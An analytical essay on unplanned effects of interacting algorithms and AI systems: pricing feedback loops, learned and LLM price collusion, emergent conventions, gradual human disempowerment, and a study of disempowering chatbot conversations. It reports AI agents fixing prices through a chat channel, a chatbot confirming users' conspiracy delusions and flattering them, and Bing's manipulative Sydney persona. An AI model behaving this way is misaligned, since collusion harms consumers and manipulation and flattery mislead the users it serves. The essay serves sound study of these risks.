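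*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* describes how Michael Eisen, who ran the laboratory, worked out the cause by watching the page for days. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Applying these two rules to the first day's prices gives the following sequence, which matches what Eisen saw.

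| Step | profnath's price | bordeebook's price |
|---|---|---|
| First day | $1,730,046 | $2,198,178 |
| profnath reprices | $2,194,441 | $2,198,178 |
| bordeebook reprices | $2,194,441 | $2,788,233 |
| profnath reprices | $2,783,493 | $2,788,233 |
| bordeebook reprices | $2,783,493 | $3,536,675 |

Each full round multiplied bordeebook's price by 1.270589 × 0.9983, or about 1.268. Ten rounds raised it nearly elevenfold, to its peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. About 29 rounds would multiply any starting price by a thousand.

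Neither rule would have produced a price in the millions on its own. Against a rival whose price stayed at $100, profnath would have charged $99.83 and bordeebook $127.06. Profnath presumably wanted to be slightly cheaper than the competition. Eisen guesses that bordeebook did not own a copy and meant to buy one elsewhere if an order came in, so it needed a margin. Both rules make commercial sense, and both programs worked. The price reached the millions only because each program used the other's output as its input.

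The price grows whenever the product of the two sellers' multipliers is above 1. With profnath's at 0.9983, any markup above about 0.17% by the other seller would have been enough. A markup of 0.2% raises the price by about 0.03% a round, so the price would take about 23,000 rounds to grow a thousandfold. That is more than sixty years at one round a day, but about sixteen days at one round a minute. A feedback loop that would be harmless when people update prices by hand may therefore cause harm when programs do it.

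If the product is below 1, the price falls. Darius and colleagues distinguish stable feedback, in which some influences reinforce a change and others counteract it, from unstable feedback, in which all of them reinforce it. Nothing in the two pricing rules counteracted the rise. An upper limit of $200 in either program would have stopped it, but as Eisen points out, neither program checked whether its prices were reasonable. Someone eventually noticed, and on 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, after which bordeebook's program lowered its own price to $134.97.

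Darius and colleagues describe a similar loop for language models. Models learn from text on the web, people publish the models' output there, and the next models learn from that. The quality of the web can hold up if people correct the mistakes first, but if software collects the text uncorrected, each generation of models may inherit the last one's errors and add its own.

### Learning to keep prices high

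The Amazon sellers used fixed rules. More worryingly, programs that learn by trial and error can keep prices high because each has learned that undercutting is unprofitable.

When rivals sell similar products, each has a reason to charge a little less than the others, which pushes prices down to a competitive level. Firms can avoid this by colluding. High prices alone do not prove collusion, since they might come from software that sets prices badly, so economists look for a scheme of reward and punishment in which a firm that cuts its price can expect the others to retaliate.

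Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning programs could arrive at such a scheme by themselves. They simulated a market with two sellers and gave each a program that used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table of how good each action has turned out to be in each situation. The situation was the pair of prices that the two sellers had charged in the previous period. With 15 possible prices there were 225 situations, and so 3,375 entries in the table. After each sale the program updated one entry:

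new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit just earned + δ × best value available next)

The learning rate α sets how fast new experience replaces old. The discount factor δ, normally 0.95, sets how much future profit counts relative to present profit. The programs chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price rated highest in the table. They could not communicate, had no prior knowledge of the market, and were not instructed to collude.

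Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings, and measured profit on a scale where 0 is the competitive outcome and 1 is what a perfect cartel would earn. Across their main grid of settings the programs averaged between 0.70 and 0.90. When one seller cut its price, the other responded by charging low prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to the old level. With three or four sellers the effect was weaker but still substantial.

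They also tried removing what the scheme would need to work. Programs with no memory of past prices cannot punish anyone, and these made only modest extra profits. When the researchers made the programs short-sighted by lowering δ to 0.35, the profit gain fell from over 0.80 to 0.16, and up to 0.12 of the remaining gain could be a side effect of allowing only 15 prices. Both changes come close to cutting the connection between the programs, which priced more or less competitively once they could not respond to each other or gave little weight to future responses.

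A serious problem with these results is that the programs learned slowly, taking 850,000 periods on average in the middle of the grid. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) compares this with petrol stations in Germany, where prices change about once an hour. At that rate, a million periods would last 114 years. The paper also reports that more advanced programs learned to collude much faster in the same simulated market, though only in some runs.

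*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, gives other reasons for caution. Q-learning programs do not collude if they keep experimenting enough, and collusion learned in a training environment broke down when researchers moved the programs to a different market. The survey also finds little evidence that firms use Q-learning much for pricing. Firms do use some kind of pricing software, though. Calvano and colleagues cite a study of more than 1,600 best-selling Amazon items in which over a third of the sellers had automated their prices by 2015.

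### Language models as sellers

A language model does not need 114 years of practice, because its training text already includes a great deal about competition. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, let language models set prices in a simulated market and found that the models quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being instructed to. Apparently innocuous changes to the wording of the instructions affected how far prices rose above that level. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) calls this autonomous algorithmic collusion, meaning high prices that learning or AI-based algorithms produce although nobody designed them to collude.

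Later experiments show that the result depends heavily on how the operator sets the agent up. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) used a market where collusion is especially hard, because two sellers offer identical goods and the cheaper one gets every customer. Two agents kept prices high when the language model set a price every period after reading a list of past prices, including its rival's. In another configuration, the model received only a summary of how its own prices had performed, and every 25 or 50 periods it issued a set of probabilities from which software drew the actual prices. Two agents set up this way soon drove prices down almost to cost.

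Bichler and colleagues then changed one feature at a time, in a market where the two products differed somewhat. Whether the model issued a price or a set of probabilities made little difference. Hiding the rival's price and replacing the raw list with a summary had the largest effects. With full lists and rivals' prices visible, 96% to 99% of the agents' written notes discussed the opponent, for instance how to avoid a price war, compared with 3% to 6% when the agents saw summaries and rivals' prices were hidden. Such notes may not reflect what the model computes, and single runs varied widely, so Bichler and colleagues treat the experiments as evidence about the mechanism but not its exact size.

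One run shows how simple the process that raises prices can be. A language model competed against a rule that raised its price by one step after a sale and lowered it by one step after no sale. From the third period, the model charged exactly the same price as the rule. Tied prices split the customers, so the rule counted each tie as a sale and raised its price, and the model matched the increase. By period 21 both had reached the highest price the market allowed, and they stayed there. This was a single run, but the steps are as easy to follow as those in the Amazon case.

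The same kind of agent could not keep its price high against a program that calculated what every possible price would have earned. The program priced a step or two below the model and took 71% of the profits over 300 periods, and the model gave up its high price after about 200. The agents that worked from summaries undercut ordinary learning programs, which drove prices down and earned the agents 71% to 72% of the profits. A firm may therefore adopt a language model because it competes well, and high prices may come only after its rivals adopt one too.

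These agents never exchanged a message, but some agents that can communicate fix prices as human cartels do. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes simulated traders that were told only to maximise their profit over the session and were given an optional chat channel. According to the post, models from every major developer repeatedly used the channel to fix prices, and one proposed that all sellers ask 63 in the next round with "no undercutting". This is a forum report of a simulation, so it deserves less weight than the other experiments. It is also a borderline case of emergence, because no person specified the cartel but one agent explicitly proposed it and the others went along.

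Businesses that do not compete with each other can also produce results nobody designed. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Affonso on AI shopping agents, in which an online platform and the sellers on it each learn to exploit the agents' biases. Their strategies complement each other and leave buyers worse off, without any agreement between them.

### Shared conventions

A convention is a practice that people follow because others follow it, such as driving on the left. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) studied whether language models could form a convention without a leader. They put the models in pairs and rewarded each pair for choosing the same name for something. Whole populations settled on one name. A population could come to favour a name even when the models, tested alone, had no preference for it.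 A committed minority could also get the rest to switch.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how separate AI systems can produce a result nobody designed. Suppose thousands of delivery agents from different firms meet in pairs, and each must label a parcel A or B. A pair succeeds only if both choose the same label, so each agent uses the label it met most often in its last five meetings. If 55% of agents initially use A, the chance that at least three of an agent's last five partners used A is 59%. Once 59% of agents use A, that chance rises to 67%, and once 67% use it, to 80%. Soon all the agents use A, although their rule doesn't favor either label.

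Now suppose that everybody uses A, and a fixed share of agents starts using B and never switches back. If this share is 15%, a few ordinary agents meet enough of them to switch, and the use of B settles at about 20%. If the share is 20%, enough ordinary agents switch to persuade the rest, and everybody ends up using B. The tipping point for this rule is about 16.5%. Agents with longer memories, or with some preference of their own, would have a different tipping point, but such models typically show little change below that point and a complete switch above it.

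Some shared patterns can do harm. Darius and colleagues describe an experiment by Larooij and Törnberg, who built a small social network with only AI agents as users. People usually blame division on social media on the algorithms that choose what each user sees. This network had no such algorithm, but echo chambers still formed and came into conflict with one another.

*Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (Auber, 2026) describes AI agents that formed something closer to a social order. Each agent controlled a small square of a shared picture, with no goal and no score. At first each drew elaborate designs, and the whole looked like a jumble. When Auber limited how much the agents could describe, they began to imitate one another, and a few received more attention than the rest. In the final stage, the agents also predicted what the picture would become and could see a ranking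 of the best predictors. They then copied those predictors, which strengthened the predictors' lead.

Auber concludes that such inequality is unavoidable in systems that interact and predict. His experiments, which he calls preliminary, cannot support so strong a conclusion. The hierarchy was clearest when the agents could see a ranking that Auber had supplied. The earlier, weaker inequality is more interesting because the rules did not specify whom the agents should follow.

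### Many copies of one model

Separate systems can also act alike because they use the same model. Cao and Hu (2026), in *Collusive Pricing Under LLM*, analyse a market in which two sellers rely on the same pre-trained language model for pricing. One quantity they analyse is the model's bias towards recommending high prices. A seller that followed such a bias alone would lose customers to its rival, but it might lose none if the rival were getting the same advice.

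Sharing a model can have a large effect in hiring. Suppose ten employers use screening software, and each program wrongly turns down one suitable applicant in five. If the programs make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten turn down the same suitable person is about one in ten million. If all ten run the same model with the same settings, it is one in five. Each employer's screening is as accurate as before, but a fifth of suitable applicants now cannot get a job from any of the ten.

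The ten programs give identical refusals because they share a model. They do not respond to one another, so this is not emergence in the strict sense, and cutting any connection between them would change nothing. The model's developer never decided to shut anyone out of a whole labour market. Outsiders can easily mistake such cases for coordination, because ten identical refusals look much like an agreement.

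Shared models produce emergence when the systems using them also affect one another. Suppose a thousand drivers can take a main road, which always takes 20 minutes, or a side street, which takes 10 minutes when empty and a minute more for every 50 cars on it. If half of them take the side street, both routes take 20 minutes. But if every car runs the same software and reads the same traffic report showing the side street empty, all thousand take it and the journey lasts 30 minutes. After the next report, they all go back to the main road, the side street empties, and the cycle repeats. Different programs would spread the drivers out without anyone planning it, and a developer who anticipated the problem could write software that did the same.

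The pricing experiments suggest that configuration can matter as much as the model. Bichler and colleagues got both high and competitive prices from the same broad class of language models by changing what the agents could see. An inspector therefore cannot tell whether two firms will behave alike just from knowing that they use the same model.

### When a network behaves like an agent

Cristianini, Ladyman and Scantamburlo argue in *Social Machinery and Intelligence* that a network of people and machines can form a single agent with a goal that none of the people involved shares or knows about.

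Their clearest example is the ESP game, an online game in which two strangers see the same picture and score when they type the same word. The best way to score is to type whatever the picture most obviously shows. People play for fun, and the system ends up with accurate labels for its pictures. Experiments with the game suggested that 5,000 players could label more than 400 million images in a month. YouTube's recommendations are another case. Viewers want to be entertained but may not want to watch for long, while the system learns from their choices what will keep them watching.

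Cristianini and colleagues define an agent as anything that can act on its environment. They call an agent autonomous if its own internal processes choose its actions, a definition that includes thermostats. An agent is goal-driven if it does better than random choice at bringing about some outcome. They follow the cybernetician Stafford Beer in judging a system's purpose by what it does, whatever its designer intended. By these definitions, an ant colony choosing a new nest is a goal-driven agent, although no ant knows the plan.

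This standard is easy to meet. The two sellers on Amazon did far better than chance at raising the price of a book about flies, yet it would be odd to say that they were trying to. To literally have a goal, a network should at least reach the same outcome by another route when somebody blocks the first. Its goal should also help people predict what it will do in untested conditions. For the goal to be the network's own and not its makers', it would have to be one that nobody gave it.

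The Amazon pair does not correct for interference. Its prices would climb again from any level, but only because the same multiplication applies at every price. If bordeebook had lowered its markup to 0.1%, prices would have fallen and nothing in the pair would have pushed them back up. The Q-learning programs come closer to correcting for interference. When one of them cut its price, the pair punished the cut and gradually returned to the old level. Each program was maximising its own profit and had learned what the other would do, which explains the return without assuming that the pair aimed at high prices, though that assumption would also predict it correctly.

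YouTube's system adapts to its viewers much better than either pair. It pursues a goal in a fairly full sense, but its engineers chose that goal, which was to maximise clicks and viewing time. Nobody designed how it reaches the goal, including any habits it gives its viewers along the way. The OpenAI agents of July 2026 would be a stronger case if, as the UN panel claims, they together pursued a goal nobody had assigned. That depends partly on whether the agents divided up the work and took over from one another when one failed. If many copies of a model each hit on the same idea, their behaviour would be correlated, but they would not be a collective agent.

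Such a network can be hard to steer, whether or not it counts as an agent. Cristianini and colleagues note that a platform's owners may want to stop outrageous videos from spreading, but can act only on the rules and incentives of individual participants. They say that getting a particular result from the whole network by changing the rules for its participants is a largely open technical problem.

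### From pattern to control

Whether a result nobody designed amounts to control depends on whether people can set it aside and end the arrangement that produced it. The cases above differ widely on this.

The Amazon programs set an absurd price with nobody monitoring it, but this gave them no control over anyone. A buyer could still get a used copy for $35.54, and the episode ended within a day once someone noticed. Only one seller had to reset its price, because the other seller's program followed it down.

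Colluding price agents could be more serious. The customers in the experiments were simulated, so the agents controlled no one. But if such agents set the rents in a town where people had to live, tenants could not ignore the prices. Each landlord could switch off the software, but would have little reason to while it was making money. Competition law might not help either, because it usually targets explicit agreements, as Calvano and colleagues observe. A landlord who undercut the others, as the tougher program did in the experiment by Bichler and colleagues, could still end the arrangement. Such control would therefore last only where new competitors were rare or the agents were good at punishing them.

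Conventions bind people in a different way. If the agents of most firms settled on a booking procedure that only other agents could follow, a person without an agent could not book with those firms. No firm could change this alone, because an agent that used the old procedure would fail to make bookings. Enough firms acting together could change it, as the committed minority did in the parcel example, but they would first have to know that they needed to act together and roughly how many of them it would take.

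The case of an applicant rejected by ten identical programs meets the tests for control most fully. If the employers reject people automatically, the software decides, and the applicant can neither override it nor get a different answer from another of the ten employers. Any one employer could change its software, but that would open only one of the ten jobs. The employer also has no particular reason to change it, because it has plenty of other applicants and never sees that the other nine have rejected the same person.

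## The argument that people could lose control without anyone intending it

An applicant whom ten identical programs have rejected can still vote, join a protest, or refuse to buy from the ten employers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could weaken these powers too, through a long run of ordinary decisions to replace people with something cheaper or better. Unlike the delegation argument, this one concerns a society's economy, culture and government all at once. It comes down to five premises:

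1. Institutions have served people partly because they needed people's labour and consent.
2. AI will offer cheaper or better substitutes for people in most of their roles.
3. Competition pushes each institution to adopt the substitutes.
4. As institutions come to need people less, the pressures that kept them responsive weaken.
5. No AI has to seek power for this to happen.

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could lose most of their influence over the institutions that shape their lives, and that the loss could be permanent. They claim that today's institutions give people a fair amount of what they want, but not that these institutions are just.

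People keep institutions serving human interests partly on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting. They also influence institutions without trying, because an army, a factory or a tax office that runs on human work needs people who are healthy, trained and willing to turn up. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

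### Economy, culture and state

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, the value of everything the country produces, and pay for labour has made up about 60% for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues use coffee to show how spending and pay are connected. Farmers, hauliers and baristas supply it because customers pay them, and customers can pay because they are paid for their own work. If AI did most of the work, the money would go to whoever owned the AI, and producers would cater to those owners.

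Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people could move to others. A calculator does the sum, but someone still has to know which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may come to do both. A firm that kept people in charge would then be slower than its rivals, and it would have to pay social contributions and follow labour rules that have few equivalents for software. Students would avoid training for jobs they expected to disappear, which would make those jobs disappear sooner. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages rise for a while as automation spreads, then collapse before machines can do every task.

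People might stay rich if they owned shares or the government paid them an income, but they could still have less and less say in what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run firms would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggled to afford necessities in a fast-growing economy.

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a population of ideas and habits that compete to spread. Harmful ideas have always needed living people to pass them on, so a creed that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote, recommended and read much of what circulates, an idea could spread without doing its human followers any good. An early case is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes manipulative personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations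 with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text went into the training data of later models. Models from other companies now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

Kulveit and colleagues say that Sydney did little harm. Sydney is also weak evidence that ideas can spread without people, because people who found it funny or alarming did most of the spreading. People have also limited its spread, since AI companies now usually modify their products to keep it out.

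Governments depend on taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Political scientists have long noticed that "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and need little tax from their citizens, tend to be less answerable to them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government living on taxes from AI companies would likewise tend to be less answerable to its citizens. Soldiers and police can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and AI-run surveillance and weapons would remove that check. Elections might continue, but politicians could come to rely on AI to advise them on which laws to pass, draft those laws, and tell them what existing law means.

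### When one remedy creates another problem

People might hope to use one of these institutions to correct another, for instance by using the state to protect wages, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that such influence can also do damage. The tobacco industry used its money for decades to influence both governments and public attitudes to smoking.

Even a well-meant correction can move the problem elsewhere. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes the AI companies to pay every citizen an income. Nobody would go hungry, but citizens would depend on the government for money, and it would no longer depend on their taxes. It would then have less reason to listen to them and more ways to punish them. If the state censored harmful AI-made content, it would gain power over what people read. If voters got more direct power over the state, anyone who could sway them would gain influence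 over it too.

This part of the argument identifies a real difficulty, but it does not show that the corrections would fail. A government can pay people an income and still face elections and courts. Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how much the payments would weaken the elections.

### Do institutions serve people only because they need them?

Governments also support people whose work they do not need, such as pensioners and people who have never been able to work. Law, habit and conscience presumably account for some of this, and AI would not obviously remove them. A defender of the first premise can answer that pensioners vote, and that the workers who pay for them expect to grow old themselves. The premise is also only that institutions serve people *partly* out of need.

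Rentier states are the best historical evidence for the fourth premise, but they do not all behave alike. Norway grew rich on oil and stayed a democracy. It had held elections for generations before it found the oil, and it still taxes its citizens heavily, so its government never stopped needing them. This suggests that institutions built when people had bargaining power can last well after some of that power has gone. No country has yet reached the point of barely needing its people, so there is no direct evidence of what would happen then.

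The second premise is a forecast. Klarna's promise to rehire people for customer service shows that a substitute can be cheaper and still not good enough, and people may always prefer a human nurse or priest. The reply is that AI will improve, and a preference for human nurses protects nurses only while enough patients have the money to pay them. The wage model makes the forecast hard to check early, because if wages rise before they collapse, a decade of rising wages would fit both the view that AI is replacing people and the view that it is making them more productive.

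### Who chooses which AI survives

Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* replies to the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argues that competition between companies and armies works like natural selection and will favour selfish AIs. The essay compares AI systems to domestic animals, which it defines as animals whose reproduction people control. Dogs are mostly friendly because breeders got rid of the ones that attacked people. According to the essay, people control AI systems in the same way, since designers, programmers, consumers and regulators decide which are built and released, and GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by itself. If chatbots behave dangerously, companies hurry to fix them.

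This is a fair answer to the fear that competition will produce hostile machines, although it depends on people keeping control of which systems are released. It is a much weaker answer to Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument holds even if AI is friendly. People would replace a colleague with a helpful and honest system sooner than with a dangerous one. Employers who each choose a good system still don't decide together how many people will keep their jobs. Consumers can also influence which systems succeed only by spending money, and if the second premise is right, most of them would have less of it.

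Regulators can address the combined effect of AI adoption, and voters can tell them to. A law could require humans to make certain decisions, or forbid AI systems to own property. Kulveit and colleagues recommend measures like these, along with taxes on AI revenue to support human work, but expect them to serve mostly as stopgaps. Each measure gives up some of the benefit of AI, and the more it gives up, the more firms gain by evading it. A country that adopted strict limits when others did not might also become poorer and weaker than its rivals.

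However, pressure from rivals varies greatly between institutions. An army or an exporter that falls behind may suffer badly. A primary school or a planning office has no foreign competitor that could take its work, and voters who wanted to keep people in charge there could do so by paying their salaries. A government short of money might still cut those jobs, but that would be a budget choice that the next government could reverse. Kulveit and colleagues' third premise is strongest for trade and defence, and weakest for the local services that people deal with most often.

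### Would people simply let it happen?

The philosopher Petr Jedlička makes the most detailed criticism of the argument in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that reinforces the loss of influence and leave out feedback that would hold it back. He says they portray the public as onlookers, although disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Opponents of AI have already gone on hunger strike and tried to corrupt developers' training data, and American screenwriters demanded protective rules in 2023. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than the textile workers did.

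Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has strong traditions of labour protection and market regulation, China's government controls both the technology and public discussion of it, and the United States regulates lightly. He therefore doubts that the same loss of influence would happen everywhere. His own concept, the social singularity, is the point when people's expectations of advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development before the technology arrives. The name plays on "technological singularity", a hypothetical moment when AI progress escapes human control.

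He goes a little too far in saying that Kulveit and colleagues consider only reinforcing feedback. They ask why people would not notice the process and coordinate to stop it, and they discuss regulation, redistribution and revolution. But they mostly argue that these responses would fail, without saying how strong each would be or how long it would take. A gradual process leaves time for resistance, so it matters how fast the process moves compared with the response, and neither side has measured this.

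How well resistance works also depends on when it happens. A strike hurts an employer who needs the strikers, but if studios could make equally popular films without writers, a writers' strike would save them money. Resistance is therefore most likely to work while the second premise is still false for the people resisting, which is also when they have least reason to be alarmed. Jedlička's examples fit this pattern closely. The machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived, and he accepts that today's protests are too small to halt AI's spread.

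He also concedes that unrest can strengthen the existing order for decades if the government suppresses it, and he thinks events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before a revolt interrupted them. His criticism is therefore narrower than it first appears, because he gives good reasons to doubt a smooth and uniform slide but does not show that the resistance would win.

### What about the owners?

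If AI systems produced nearly everything, the people who own them would be enormously powerful. One could object that this would be a familiar kind of oligarchy, in which some people control others through AI. The owners could also stop the process, since nothing physically prevents a company's founder from insisting on human managers.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that competition constrains owners too. A founder who kept human managers could lose her market to rivals using faster software, and owners who delegated to software might be unable to follow what it was doing. To argue that wealth does not guarantee lasting power, they cite the English landed aristocracy, which was strong at the start of the industrial revolution and later lost out to entrepreneurs. But the aristocrats lost to other people, so their decline does not show that owners would lose to their own machines. Owners who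 can still dismiss the software also keep more control than the employees it replaced.

This objection is a strong one against the idea that *all* people would lose control. But a citizen with no job and no shares would be little better off under an oligarchy, except that she might be able to petition, tax or overthrow the people in charge. The fifth premise holds even if the objection is right. Companies already lobby against AI regulation to protect their profits, and governments already compete to build stronger AI. Neither depends on AI wanting power.

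### When lost influence becomes a catastrophe

People have often lost their influence over a government and got it back. Spaniards could not choose their government for almost four decades after Franco won the civil war in 1939, but they voted freely again in 1977. A measurement in 1960 would have shown that they had very little political influence, but not that the loss was permanent.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes this difference part of its definition of permanent disempowerment, which it analyses as one way AI might end humanity's future. In this outcome, people survive and perhaps live comfortably, but they have lost meaningful influence over where civilisation is going and permanently have no realistic means of restoring it. Dependence on machines, temporary delegation, or an interruption of control that ends is not enough.

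They express the two conditions with separate quantities. The first, H(t), runs from 0 to 1 and stands for how much meaningful influence people have at time t. The second is a probability:

Q = P(people keep or regain influence, given that the process happens)

The probability of permanent loss is then 1 − Q. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, AI already runs most of one country's government, so H is 0.1, but the old ministries, courts and trained staff still exist, and Q is 0.9. In a second country, people still make many of the decisions and H is 0.6, but the government is dismantling everything it would need to govern without AI, and Q is 0.3. The first country has lost more influence so far, but the second is much more likely to lose it permanently, with a probability of 0.7 compared with 0.1.

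Sienicki and Sienicki offer no way to calculate H or Q, and say that H is not a calibrated scale. Anyone who tried to measure H would have to decide which kinds of influence count and whose. A low Q does not prove that a loss is permanent, since it only expresses how likely the assessor thinks that is. Even a long failure to recover would not prove permanence without some reason why recovery would stay impossible.

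Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to think the loss of control could be permanent. They observe that even the worst regimes of the past relied on people, and so eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. Franco's Spain still needed workers, soldiers and officials. If AI did all of that work, a government could ignore the population indefinitely, and AI-run policing might stop a revolt before it began. The argument for permanence therefore requires the second and fourth premises to be almost completely true, in nearly every role and nearly every country. People could strike if a tenth of essential work still needed them, and a large country that kept people in charge could help the others or at least show that it was possible.

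So the argument gives better grounds for expecting people to lose influence than for expecting them never to regain it. Some researchers are much more pessimistic. Kulveit and colleagues quote Andrew Critch, who personally estimates an additional 50% chance that, once AI matches human abilities in general, humanity will gradually cede control of the Earth in a way that leads to extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to give a probability, but note that a risk estimate counting only outcomes that begin with a disaster would leave out gradual disempowerment.

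### What 1.5 million conversations showed

AI developers do not usually test for this kind of risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Ze Shen Chin, 2025) lists gradual loss of control separately from sudden loss, and of the two, leading developers' capability tests typically address only sudden loss.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest relevant measurement, and it concerns individual users. It examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper defines people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

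One example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her into judging that jobs matter more than trees, against her own values. Or she might know the facts and her own mind but, short of time, let the chatbot write a public comment that misstates her view.

A transcript rarely shows what somebody truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. One AI model discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. A severe case of distorted belief would be a chatbot confirming a user's delusion about a government plot, and a severe case of distorted action would be a user handing over many decisions in different parts of life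 to the chatbot.

The most common kind of severe case, the potential to distort beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily if it behaved as Claude did. The other two kinds of severe case were less common, but each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance in an acute crisis.

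About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all use. In some of the worst cases, the chatbot told users that relatives or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages, with instructions on when to send them.

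Sharma and colleagues also found signs that the harm had happened. Users had apparently adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations and taken an action that did not fit their values in 0.018%. Some users sent a message the chatbot had drafted and came back to say they immediately regretted it. Both percentages are probably too low, because users who regret a message may not tell the chatbot, and users who believe something false do not know it is false.

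The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale this counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe". The first filter also missed about a tenth of the moderate and severe cases. Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad picture, not a precise count. They studied one company's chatbot for eight days and looked at each conversation separately, so they could not see whether anyone became more dependent over time.

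To look for a trend, they rated more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had given a thumbs up or down. Moderate and severe potential became more common, rising sharply around June 2025. New Claude models came out at about that time, but the rise continued over several months. The people who leave ratings may also have changed, or users may have grown more willing to talk to a chatbot about their troubles. The data are not enough to separate these explanations.

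### From conversations to institutions

The same ratings give reason to doubt that consumers will select AI that is good for them. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them, even when the conversation showed that they had come to believe something false. Ratings were well below average only when users had already made judgments or taken actions that went against their own values, which they often said they regretted. Consumers who choose AI by what pleases them at the time may therefore choose AI that flatters them.

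Companies do not have to follow those ratings. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into taking over a user's judgement, and had Claude produce up to 32 answers to each. They then chose the answer that scored highest with a preference model, a program used in training chatbots to predict which answers people prefer. The chosen answers were disempowering about as often as the rest, so choosing answers this way neither made the problem much worse nor corrected it. The prompts were artificial and the grading was noisy, so this shows little about ordinary use.

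None of this measures whether institutions still need people. Sharma and colleagues say that the process Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen with or without much situational disempowerment. By their definition, a translator who loses her job to software, understands exactly why, and votes according to her values is not disempowered, even if nobody needs her labour again. Losing a skill counts only if people need it to see the world accurately or act on their values, so someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered either. Conversely, a man whom a chatbot persuades to send his wife a cruel message has suffered a real loss, but it has no effect on any government.

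Sharma and colleagues suggest a possible connection, in which people working with AI compete with people working alone before AI systems compete with people directly. If people using AI worked faster but their output reflected their values less faithfully, they could still win most of the work, and more and more of the economy and culture would drift away from what people want. To test this, researchers would have to compare what the two groups produced and find out which won the business. Counting troubling conversations does neither, though it does suggest that some users' values are reflected less faithfully in some parts of their lives.

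For evidence on institutions, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the shares of GDP that go to labour and to AI, the fraction of major company decisions made mainly by AI systems, how much those systems spend without supervision, the complexity of new laws, and how much voting still changes what governments do. Labour's share might give an earlier warning than wages, because pay can rise while the share falls. But it would not show much of what they fear about the state, such as ministers signing laws that only an AI has read. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that there is no external reference point for measuring how well many of these institutions serve people.

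## Cases between intended and unintended influence

An employer who replaces a clerk with software intends to replace her. He probably foresees that she will struggle to find another job and goes ahead anyway, and he may never think about what happens to wages if thousands of employers do the same. Labelling the whole decision "designed" or "emergent" hides these differences, so it makes more sense to ask what people knew and wanted when each effect came about.

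### Five grades

Suppose that more lorries start using a residential street. Depending on how this happened, the effect belongs to one of five grades.

| Grade | What defines it | How the lorries got there |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | Someone aims at the effect. | A planner tells the traffic system to send lorries down the street. |
| Foreseen and accepted | Someone expects the effect, does not want it for its own sake, and goes ahead. | The planner wants a quiet main square and knows that the lorries will use the street instead. |
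| Unforeseen, with one design choice as the cause | Nobody expects the effect, but changing a single choice would remove it. | A programmer left road widths out of the traffic system's map. |
| Arising only from interaction | Nobody expects the effect, and disconnecting the systems would remove it. | Each haulier's routing program avoids the roads that the other programs have filled. |
| Noticed, then kept | Someone who could end an unplanned effect learns of it and leaves it in place. | The council finds out about the lorries, considers a barrier and decides against it. |

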